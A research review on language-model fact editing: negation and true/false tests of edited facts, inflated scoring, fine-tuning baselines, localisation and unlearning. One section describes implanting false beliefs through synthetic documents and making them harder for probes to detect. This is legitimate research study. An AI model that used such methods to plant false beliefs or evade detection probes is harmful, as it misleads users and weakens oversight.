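*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tests whether edited models have learned a fact or only a link between a subject and a word. The researchers compare editing with adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon. An editing method also looks for a small change that produces a chosen output, so it might succeed through a shortcut unrelated to meaning.

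In one edit, researchers changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. A model that has learned this should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Standard benchmarks don't include such negated prompts. The researchers also reversed the test by editing the model with the statement that her mother tongue is *not* English and then using the ordinary prompt.

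They made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100, using nine methods. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the target word after MEMIT edits. An answer counted only if every token matched.

| Dataset | Normal edit, normal prompt | Normal edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, normal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
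| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

The other eight methods did little better on CounterFact, with rates on negated prompts ranging from 66.9 per cent for MEMIT-LTI to 76.7 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT's rates on CounterFact were 93.4 per cent for normal prompts and 72.2 per cent for negated ones.

The position of the edit helps explain these results. The two prompts about Darrieux are identical up to her name, so the edited layers add the same vector at "Darrieux" whether or not "not" follows. When the researchers use a negated statement for the edit, they search for a vector that makes "English" probable after "is not", and this vector can also make "English" probable after "is".

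#### How an unedited model would do

The same restriction applies to facts that a model learned in training. An unedited model must also process "Darrieux" before it reaches "not", so it can account for the negation only afterward, and it may not do so reliably. The paper's negation results do not include a control that tests this by giving the unedited model the negated prompt and counting how often it answers "French".

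If the unedited model answered "French" to 65 per cent of negated prompts, MEMIT's 69.4 per cent would suggest that the model handles an edited fact much like any other, and that its trouble with negation came from training. If the unedited model did so for only 5 per cent, the edit would be bypassing a process that normally works, and the case for a shortcut would be much stronger. Without the unedited model's rate, the experiment shows that edited models often mishandle negation, but not that editing causes the failure.

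The WikiCounterfact results are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. After editing, Llama-3 gave the target answer to only 4 to 8 per cent of negated prompts, compared with 65 to 78 per cent of normal ones, so the word "not" clearly changed what the model wrote.

The more common measure checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one, and this was still true for 76 to 81 per cent of the same negated prompts. Both results can be correct, because the model may usually continue with some third word after "not" and still assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Long answers, such as the target "British Broadcasting Corporation" in this dataset, may also lower the exact-match rate, since one wrong token is enough to fail. Whether the methods fail on WikiCounterfact therefore depends on the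 measure, as the rankings of editors did in the comparison by Pohl and colleagues.

### True or false

In another test, the researchers had the model reply "True" or "False" to a complete statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". They excluded cases where the unedited model gave neither reply and cases where the reply was "True" both before and after the edit.

After MEMIT edits, Llama-3 answered "True" to 64.6 per cent of the remaining CounterFact statements, although it had completed 98.2 per cent of the normal prompts with the new answer. On MQuAKE, the figures were 32.8 and 96.7 per cent. Qwen2.5, also edited with MEMIT, answered "True" to only 37.3 per cent of the CounterFact statements.

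These results show that an edited model can produce a new answer without being able to use it to judge a statement, but they do not establish why. If the edit only suppressed the old fact, the model could still draw on that fact to reply "False", so suppression could produce the same result as a shortcut. Alternatively, the search may have found a vector that produces the word "English" but does not help the model check a statement, much as edits to the first hop of a chained question can fail.

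With Llama-3, MEMIT-LTI did worse than MEMIT on this test on all four datasets, and the edited model accepted only 54.4 per cent of the CounterFact statements. We might have expected MEMIT-LTI to do better if its constraints had taught the model to use an edited fact as it would use one stated in the prompt.

A damaged model that accepts every statement would score highly on this test, because the expected reply is always "True". This may have happened with Qwen2.5 on MQuAKE. After EMMET edits, the model gave the new answer to only 38.2 per cent of normal prompts but accepted 74.1 per cent of the statements. With the other eight methods, it accepted between 11.9 and 16.8 per cent. Adding false statements about the same subjects would show whether the model can tell the two kinds of statement apart.

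### Scoring with the right answer as a guide

The scoring procedure can also make an edit look more successful than it is. Many evaluations use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct beginning of an answer before checking each further token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model can be marked correct on "Röntgen" after being given "Wilhelm Conrad", even if it would have begun with another name on its own.

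Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much this and other scoring practices affect scores. They built a dataset called QAEdit from 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions and used editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. With Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods corrected an average of 38.5 per cent of these answers under realistic testing. Under the usual procedure, the average score across three models was about 96 per cent.

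The switch to realistic testing accounts for most of this gap, since scores also fell sharply on zsRE and CounterFact. Yang and colleagues made one edit at a time to Llama-3-8b for 3,000 questions to separate the effects of the practices. The table shows success in per cent, and each row adds one change to the row above it. The ROME column refers to the repaired version, FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE is a method that stores edits in a separate codebook.

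| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| Task instructions in the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 |
| Answer no longer cut to the right length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 |

Removing teacher forcing lowered the scores of FT-M, ROME and MEMIT by 8 to 14 percentage points. The last change lowered them even more, by 17 to 23 points. The usual procedure cuts off an answer once it is as long as the correct one, which hides whatever the model would have written next. One edited model correctly gave "April 1st" as the date of April Fools' Day and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others repeated a correct name over and over.

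Without task instructions, truncating the answer had an even larger effect. ROME's success rate fell from 95.4 to 47.8 per cent when the model generated until it stopped on its own, while removing teacher forcing had lowered it by less than 2 points.

How serious these failures are depends on how the model is used. Someone who reads "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times in a row still gets the right name. Much of the final drop therefore comes from edited models continuing to generate text after the answer, rather than from edits failing to insert it. GRACE's result is more damaging because it had already fallen to 3.6 per cent before the last two changes.

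Generous scoring raises every method's score, so it does not show that the reasons given for any particular method are wrong. But it raises some scores more than others. The usual procedure ranks GRACE above ROME and MEMIT, and a designer who relied on it would have taken GRACE's 99.8 per cent as support for an idea that hardly works once the prompt changes.

### Why fine-tuning looked so weak

The case for a specialised editor also depends on how well the alternatives perform. Fine-tuning has usually been the weak baseline. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces much of its poor record to the order of training. Standard fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times, but editing researchers had trained the model on each fact until it learned it, then moved on without returning to it.

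To compare the two orders, the researchers used FT-M in both cases and divided 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B into five groups. After training on one edit at a time, the model still gave the new answer for only 51 per cent of the first group but 96 per cent of the last, so later edits had overwritten earlier ones. After repeated passes over all the edits, it gave the new answer for at least 97 per cent of every group.

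Changing the order helped some forms of fine-tuning but not all. Success on zsRE rose from 3.8 to 90.5 per cent for AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, but FT-L, which trains only on the last token of the answer, still scored zero with Llama-3. Training on several edits in each step then also reduced the damage FT-M did to the model's general abilities.

This last result differs from the one in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, where FT-M did best with one edit at a time and much worse with larger batches. Those experiments did not revisit earlier batches. Someone who knew only that result might have concluded that fine-tuning can't handle many edits at once.

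Earlier versions of fine-tuning had copied their choice of layers from locate-then-edit methods, so Yang and colleagues also questioned where fine-tuning should change the model. They tried 160 places in Llama-3-8B, including attention, and edits succeeded almost perfectly in nearly all. Edits to early layers generalised best, while edits to later layers better preserved the model's general abilities. They chose the second MLP matrix of layer 22 and called the resulting method LocFT-BF.

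The table compares it with two locate-then-edit methods after 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. Scores are percentages, and the model wrote its answers without teacher forcing. General ability is the average accuracy on five standard tests, measured after the zsRE edits. Before editing, this average was 57.3 per cent.

| Editor | zsRE, success | zsRE, generalisation | CounterFact, success | CounterFact, generalisation | General ability |
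|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 71.9 | 48.5 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 94.3 | 39.9 | 54.7 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 33.2 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning scored highest on every test except generalisation in CounterFact. Its score there was even lower with Qwen2.5-7B, at 11.8 per cent compared with MEMIT's 40.9. Yang and colleagues explain that this test puts irrelevant text before the question, and that MEMIT and AlphaEdit already use random openings during the search. When they gave LocFT-BF similar training examples, it overtook both methods. MEMIT's original advantage on this test therefore seems to come largely from the random openings, which any editor could use, rather than from writing key-value pairs into selected layers.

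Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuning. They trained only on the tokens of the new answer and enlarged the training data. They reported that fine-tuning then matched or beat specialised editors when making many edits at once.

These results support the second premise, because part of specialised editors' large lead over fine-tuning came from training the fine-tuning baseline badly. Much of the lead disappears when fine-tuning follows its standard procedure. The lead had made it seem important to choose the right place to edit and calculate a careful update.

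It is less clear that fine-tuning is now the better method. Repeated passes require access to all the edits, so when edits arrive one at a time, Yang and colleagues suggest storing them and retraining on the whole collection. MEMIT might also have done better with such a store, since Liu and colleagues found that it kept working through thousands of edits when it had a record of earlier ones.

Their comparison also leaves out locality, the test on which plain fine-tuning did badly in 2022. Tests of general ability cannot replace it, because a model can do well on school mathematics and translation while giving wrong answers about the neighbours of an edited subject. In the single-edit tests by Ye and colleagues, a simpler form of fine-tuning caused the three larger models to show subject overfitting on at least 88 per cent of questions. Running LocFT-BF on the same questions would show whether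 better training has removed that fault too.

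## Two tests of whether knowing the location helps

Yang and colleagues could insert facts by fine-tuning almost any part of Llama-3-8B, so editing a fact may not require knowing where the model stores the old one. But edits that all produce the new answer can differ in how well they hold up under rephrased questions and attempts to recover the old answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that edits to the layers that look up facts held up much better than edits to the parts of the model that causal tracing picks out. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on thousands of invented documents without choosing a location to edit, and this changed the model more deeply than AlphaEdit did.

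### Looking up a fact and producing the answer

Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the model's answer. Guo and colleagues call this output tracing and suspect that it favours the wrong components. In the two-stage account of recall, later components extract an attribute, such as an athlete's sport, from the athlete's vector. These components tend to score highly because they act on the answer directly and serve many facts. Editing them may change the answer to one kind of prompt but leave the old sport in the vector, where the model can still retrieve it when prompted differently. Guo and colleagues therefore wanted to edit only the layers that add the sport to the vector.

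They built on a Google DeepMind study of how Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The study found that the model first joins the tokens of the athlete's name, then looks up the sport, and finally extracts it at the end of the prompt.

To find the lookup layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, Guo and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predicted from one layer's internal vectors whether an athlete played basketball, baseball or football. Accuracy rose steeply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they selected the MLP layers in those ranges. Some attention heads above layer 2 also affected how the models represented the sport, but the researchers left them out because earlier studies had attributed the lookup mainly to MLP layers.

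Probes need a small set of possible answers, and CounterFact has too many, so the researchers used path patching there. This method corrupts the signal on one route between two components and measures how the answer changes. They first found the components that affect the answer directly and took these to be the extraction mechanism. They then selected the MLP layers that most affected the answer through that mechanism as the lookup layers, so this selection also depends on effects on the output.

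### The edits and the controls

Guo and colleagues made every edit by fine-tuning and varied only which weights could change. The training loss had separate terms for the new answers, the other facts in the dataset and ordinary text. In the main sports task, they changed the sport of 16 or 64 athletes to one of the other two sports. In another, they changed the sport of everyone who played a given sport, for example from basketball to golf. They also replaced 16 or 64 facts from CounterFact.

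They compared the lookup layers with components chosen by causal tracing and by attribution patching, a faster approximation of it. As controls, they trained random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers and the whole model. The lookup layers, the components chosen by the two tracing methods and the random selections all contained the same number of weights. In one CounterFact experiment, the lookup layers held 1.13 billion weights, about a hundred times as many as the matrix that ROME changes in GPT-2 XL.

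All the selections did about equally well on the prompts used in training, but they differed on multiple-choice questions. In the main sports task, models edited in the lookup layers chose the new sport more often than the others by over 40 per cent, and only these edits carried over to the new format to any meaningful extent. The advantage was slight when the edit reassigned every athlete in a sport to golf.

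On CounterFact, the lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions and disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less. They also did best on paraphrases, except when the researchers made the edits in four successive groups, where edits to random components did better.

### Relearning the old answers

To test whether the edits had only suppressed the old facts, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes whose facts had been edited, then asked about the other half. One athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so if a model again gives the true sports of the other half, it must have kept information about them.

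Retraining recovered up to 63 per cent of the old answers in the second half after edits to components chosen by causal tracing, and about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. Edits to random components, random MLP layers, all MLP layers or the whole model gave results close to those for the lookup layers. Choosing components by causal tracing therefore made an edit easier to undo in this test, and there was little reason to prefer the lookup layers to making no choice. The test was uninformative on CounterFact, where retraining never recovered more than 7 per cent.

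The same distinction matters in an experiment on unlearning, which removes a fact without supplying a new one. The researchers trained models to stop giving "basketball" as the sport of basketball players. The table shows the results as percentages; MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Weights trained | Old answer, trained prompt | Old answer, multiple choice | Other athletes correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
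| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Editing the components selected by attribution patching gave the clearest example of a superficial change. The model stopped giving the old answer to the prompt it was trained on, but still gave it in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Editing the lookup layers did far better on those questions, but only 8.6 percentage points better than editing the whole model. It also preserved slightly more general knowledge.

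Even the low figures are hard to interpret. A model with no information about the athletes would answer "basketball" about a quarter of the time, because there are only four sports to choose from. The training also covered every basketball player in the dataset, so a model could pass by avoiding the word "basketball" in questions about athletes. Changing the sports of selected athletes is a better test because that shortcut doesn't work.

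### Whether the lookup analysis explains the advantage

Guo and colleagues also used probes on the edited models. After edits to components chosen by output-based methods, the original sport could be recovered from some early layers almost every time. After edits to the lookup layers, the original sport was recovered least often and the new one earliest. Part of this result is inevitable, because in Gemma-7B both output-based methods mostly selected later MLP layers, and changing a late layer can't alter the vectors that earlier layers have already produced.

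Another measurement gives only weak support to the claim that output-based edits mainly affect the extraction mechanism. The researchers trained masks that deleted about 6 million weights from each selection. With causal tracing, the mask deleted 0.15 per cent of the weights in the extraction MLP layers and 0.13 per cent of those in the lookup layers. With attribution patching, the figures were 0.14 and 0.12 per cent, though its mask also deleted 0.60 per cent of the weights in the extraction heads. Differences this small are unlikely to explain the gap on multiple-choice questions by themselves.

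The lookup layers for sports are also early layers. Random MLP layers are a poor control for this because they come from all over the model. A better control would be to train a similar number of early MLP layers outside the lookup range. If those worked equally well, the advantage would come from editing early, and nobody would need probes to choose which layers to edit.

MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit layers 4 to 8 of Llama3-8B, which are all within the range Guo and colleagues identified for sports facts in the same model. If those layers also look up other kinds of facts, the two methods were already editing roughly the right layers when the old answers returned. So editing the wrong location may explain why fine-tuning the traced components works badly, but it can't be the only reason locate-then-edit methods fail. Guo and colleagues also edited differently, training all three matrices of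 each selected MLP with a term that protected other facts, whereas MEMIT changes one matrix per layer and computes the change from a vector at the subject's last token.

Editing in the lookup layers also doesn't guarantee that the old fact is gone. Training might leave the old signal in one of these layers and add an opposing signal in another. Both the probe and the multiple-choice question would then indicate the new sport.

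### Localisation in later unlearning research

An earlier workshop paper, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (Guo, 2024), found that automated localisation allowed smaller edits but produced much less robust unlearning than editing lookup components that researchers had identified by hand. CLUE, a newer method described in *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), tries to automate localisation differently, by finding one circuit for the facts to remove and another for the facts to keep.

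Other results are less favourable to localisation. *LACUNA* (2026), which introduces a testbed for localisation methods, cites a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that extended the conclusion of Hase and colleagues to unlearning. The study found that unlearning's success did not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods had selected. This conflicts with the main claim of Guo and colleagues only if those methods would have selected the lookup layers, and the output-based methods that Guo and colleagues tested mostly did not.

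How a model represents facts may matter, as well as where it stores them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared models using the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms. With every algorithm, models lost less of what they should have kept if they represented the facts to be removed more separately from the facts to be retained. In a model that mixes the two, even an edit in the right location may damage facts that should be retained.

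### Teaching a model a fact through documents

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on texts from an imaginary world where the new fact is true. They begin with a description of that world, several paragraphs long, that includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. The description settles questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year would still have the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

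Another language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and specific ideas for each type. It writes, criticises and revises the documents, producing 40,000 of about 500 tokens each, or roughly 20 million tokens in total. The researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and train with LoRA.

Most experiments implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The 24 false facts fell into four groups:

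- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025
- events that the training data contradicted, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- egregious falsehoods, such as the inverse cube law of gravity

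The researchers compared document training with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of the imaginary world into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit.

### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues use three measures of how deeply a model "believes" an implanted fact, meaning how closely the fact behaves like one from the model's original training.

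*Generality* is whether the model uses the fact when nobody asks about it. One implanted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The fact affects that estimate only through several steps, including that hotter ovens wear out sooner.

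*Robustness* is whether the model still states the fact when challenged. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

For both properties, Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so the scores don't show how often a model avoided taking a position.

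*Internal representation* measures whether the model's vectors for the implanted claim resemble those for true statements. A standard probe learns to separate true from false statements about general knowledge and then classifies the implanted claim. The researchers also designed a stricter probe and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and added 20 true facts that the model already knew. They then trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. Such a probe can learn to recognise implanted falsehoods in general, so a false fact that it classifies as true is hard to distinguish from real knowledge.

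### How the three methods compared

AlphaEdit performed poorly on all three measures. It often inserted only one aspect or consequence of the fact. Prompting did well on generality, but the model often dropped the fact when challenged. Document training did well on generality and robustness except with egregious facts.

In one example, the researchers implanted the claim that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when voters had rejected it. After the warning about false training, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, while the prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered that it had failed.

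More reasoning did not help models recover the truth. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning had almost no effect on its answers, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. The researchers note that such models may not have been trained to question their own assumptions.

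The standard probe was wrong about most facts after either prompting or document training. The stricter probe detected most of the facts implanted by documents, but it missed every one about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that the model treats a claim as false, because the probe may be responding to some other trace of the training.

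### Where document training fails

Document training worked least well on egregiously false claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but rejected the law when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted success well, explaining nearly 60 per cent of the variation on most measures.

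The models' support for facts implanted by training also fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a believable, detailed account of the truth. The same kind of search result led the model without this training to support falsehoods, so this weakness is not specific to implanted facts.

Training on so many documents about one topic can make a model bring it up where it doesn't belong. One model learned a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and cited the drug when asked how regulators evaluate treatments for rare neurological diseases. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data and placing a fixed marker before each document reduced such mentions but did not eliminate them. The researchers did not train the model to produce the marker, and they attribute the marker's effect to the model learning to bring up the topic mainly when the marker is present.

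*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports less generalization. Training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed their attitudes on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Attitudes may behave differently from facts such as an oven temperature, which a model needs to write a recipe.

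### The cost of each fact

Writing the documents cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku and $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano, not including training. A ROME edit needs no documents, only a short search for the value to insert.

Plausible facts may need much less text. They usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the researchers could repeat a smaller collection several times without weakening the effect. Repetition worked less well for egregious facts. For one such claim, about programming, 80 per cent of answers fitted the falsehood when the model trained on 40,000 different documents, but 50 per cent did when it trained on 2,000 for the same number of steps.

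### Location and training text

AlphaEdit's poor results don't show that choosing a location is useless, because the methods also learned from different text. AlphaEdit received short statements, while document training used 20 million tokens of varied text. Slocum and colleagues tried giving AlphaEdit many rewordings of each claim, but this didn't consistently improve its results. They also found that the claims they used were poorly suited to AlphaEdit. A statement about the Kansas vote needs context to make sense, but adding words before the subject changes the key that AlphaEdit uses.

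Their version of AlphaEdit may have been at a further disadvantage. They describe it as editing a single layer chosen by causal tracing, which is a poor way to choose a layer. They also say it changes the MLP's up-projection matrix, whereas AlphaEdit normally changes the matrix after it, though this may only be a mistake in the description.

Two further experiments suggest that the training text matters a great deal. A model trained on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tests of generality. LoRA limited to rank-one changes, the same rank as a ROME edit to one matrix, worked badly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. The low rank of ROME's update therefore does not by itself explain why edits stay shallow, although LoRA can spread its changes over more of the model.

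A direct way to test location would be to train different parts of a model on the same documents, including the lookup layers, an equally large set of other early layers, and the whole model. If training the lookup layers took fewer documents to reach the same depth, the analysis by Guo and colleagues would make document training more efficient. If all the selections did equally well, the text would matter more than which part of the model was trained.

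Slocum and colleagues improved their method mostly by varying the documents and measuring the result, but interpretability gave them one specific lead. They examined the stricter probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's vectors into simpler features, and found that the probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and asking a trained model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact. They advise against describing the fact as unexpected in the documents. If removing those words makes implanted facts harder to detect, then understanding what the model learned from the documents will have improved the method, even though no one located the fact.

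## What would show where a fact is stored

Someone who asks where a language model stores a fact may be asking any of three questions:

- Where does the model carry the information while it processes a prompt?
- Which weights produce that information?
- Which weights can an editor change to alter the answer?

A tiny invented model shows how the answers can differ. It has two layers, and each adds to two running scores, one for "Seattle" and one for "Paris". The model outputs the city with the higher score. When the prompt names the Space Needle, layer 1 adds 3 to the "Seattle" score and layer 2 adds nothing to either.

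The weights of layer 1 produce the answer, but the running scores contain the answer after both layers. Restoring those scores after either layer in a run with a garbled subject would therefore bring back "Seattle". An editor can also change the answer through either layer. If it makes layer 2 add (0, 5), the total becomes (3, 5) and the model answers "Paris", although layer 2 had no part in the original answer. The 3 points for "Seattle" remain, so the old answer returns if an unusual prompt reduces layer 2's contribution to (0, 2).

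Switching off weights to find those that produce an answer can miss some of them. Suppose both layers add (2, 0) and the rest of the prompt adds (0, 1). Switching off either layer alone leaves a total of (2, 1), so the model still answers "Seattle" and neither layer appears to matter. Real models may well behave like this, since *Summing Up the Facts* describes factual recall as several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up.

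Finding information in a vector doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, that researchers need to consider what they can legitimately conclude from finding information in a network.

### What a successful edit proves

Researchers have often tested a claim about where a fact is stored by making an edit there and checking that the model's behaviour changes as expected. Hase and colleagues point out that this check does not show that edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localisation, that editing this component is necessary, or that it is the best option. In the tiny model, the edit to layer 2 would pass the check.

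*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case where the evidence from editing looked as strong as it could be but was still misleading. The paper studies truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Its test questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions.

An earlier method trained a probe on each attention head to tell truthful answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then added a vector to each selected head's output, pointing from the average false answer to the average truthful one. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of the same size. The selected heads did far better, and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect.

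This comparison is less fair than it looks, because the probes and the added vectors come from the same activations. Where a probe does badly, the vector may be mostly noise, so an edit can fail because it is a poor edit and not because it is in the wrong place. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the model to prefer truthful answers to false ones, but allowed only changes of the form

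new vector = old vector + (a · o) W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and W is the matrix that maps them into the residual stream. Training sets a, which determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input, and b, which determines what the edit adds. Setting b to zero outside the chosen heads confines the edit to those heads.

With this method, editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training with no restriction on heads. But the random sets of heads that had failed before often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the unrestricted training, even though none of those 5 had an accurate probe.

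The result shows that the probes did not identify the good places to edit. Some places are still better than others, since 19 of the 24 heads fell short. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the text the model wrote. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, and there may be fewer places where one can change a single fact, although ROME's success at most layers of GPT-J suggests that there are still many. In either case, a claim about location needs a control edit at a random place, optimised with equal care.

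### Knowledge neurons

One early answer to the question of which weights produce a fact was that a handful of neurons do. A neuron, in this context, is one of the numbers that pass between the two matrices of an MLP layer. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a fact depends on two to five "knowledge neurons", typically in the top layers. To find them, they raised a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value w and added up the effect on P, the probability of the right answer:

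score = w ∫₀¹ P′(γw) dγ = P(w) − P(0)

P′ is the slope of P as the activation changes. The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score is the probability lost when that one neuron is switched off. To support their claim, Dai and colleagues switched off the top-scoring neurons and showed that the right answer became less probable. This is weaker support than it seems, because the score already measures almost the same thing.

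*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same search to grammar. In the test sentences, the language model BERT has to choose between singular words ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those") before a noun. The search selected the same neuron for every pair of a plural word and a noun, and another neuron for 93 per cent of the pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of those with "that". Switching off the plural neuron also made other plural words less probable, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which tends to occur with a plural noun but does not require one.

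The neurons therefore seem to respond partly to which words occur together. They also have too little influence to determine the answer. Switching them off lowered BERT's accuracy on four grammar tests by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. On editing facts, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

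Niu and colleagues also examined the editing method ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

The neurons' small effect is good evidence against the idea that two to five of them hold a fact. The grammar result shows that the search isn't specific to facts, but a model could still keep facts and grammatical patterns in the same layers. The failures with Rome and the toothache concern how much a model must be able to infer from a statement before we say that the model knows it. A model could store a fact in a few weights and still be unable to reverse it.

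Niu and colleagues recommend studying the whole circuit behind an answer, including attention. They add that existing methods for finding circuits are ad hoc and that researchers had applied them to only a few tasks.

### An attempt to explain a lookup neuron by neuron

In a 2023 project called *Fact Finding*, a team at Google DeepMind tried to work out exactly how MLP layers look up a fact. Guo and colleagues later based their lookup layers on this study of athletes. The team reduced the relevant part of Pythia 2.8B to five MLP layers, 2 to 6. These layers receive the sum of the vectors for an athlete's first name and surname, and their output indicates one of three sports. The reduced model was right for 86 per cent of the athletes in a filtered dataset.

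A linear function cannot do this job. For any linear function f of the two names,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If the two real players each score 1 for basketball, the two invented names must score 2 between them. The layers have to respond to the combination of names.

The simplest idea was that single neurons recognise whole names. A neuron could compute max(0, M + J − 1), where M is 1 if the first name is Michael and J is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and otherwise both are 0. The result is 1 only for Michael Jordan. The team derived predictions from this idea, and they failed:

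- If each neuron works alone, the five layers should not depend on one another. But cutting the connections between them did significant damage, especially the connections from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and disabled one neuron at a time. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers are both years.
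- The neurons that directly affect the answer should combine the two names themselves. On a measure of how strongly a neuron responds to the combination, its own activation function typically accounted for only about 23 per cent of the response. Earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

The team also considered a two-step process in which early layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer resemble each other, and later layers use the code to look up the sport. If so, a probe should find no trace of the sport in the early layers, but the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A looser version of the idea might still be true, and the team found it extremely hard to refute.

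One neuron in layer 5 responded mostly to baseball players, and disabling it made the model noticeably worse at naming their sport. But on Wikipedia text, the neuron also responded to the word "External" in "External Links". The team wrote that they had mostly failed at their ambitious goal.

This negative result is more informative than many successful edits, because each idea ruled out some outcomes and so could be contradicted by a test. If different facts about one person depend on different neurons, as the Michael Jordan finding suggests, it should in principle be possible to change his sport and leave the other facts alone. An editor that writes a vector at the name's last token does not separate these facts, which may contribute to subject overfitting. The evidence for separate neurons is thin, however, because it concerns one person, and disabling neurons one at a time can miss those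 that compensate for each other.

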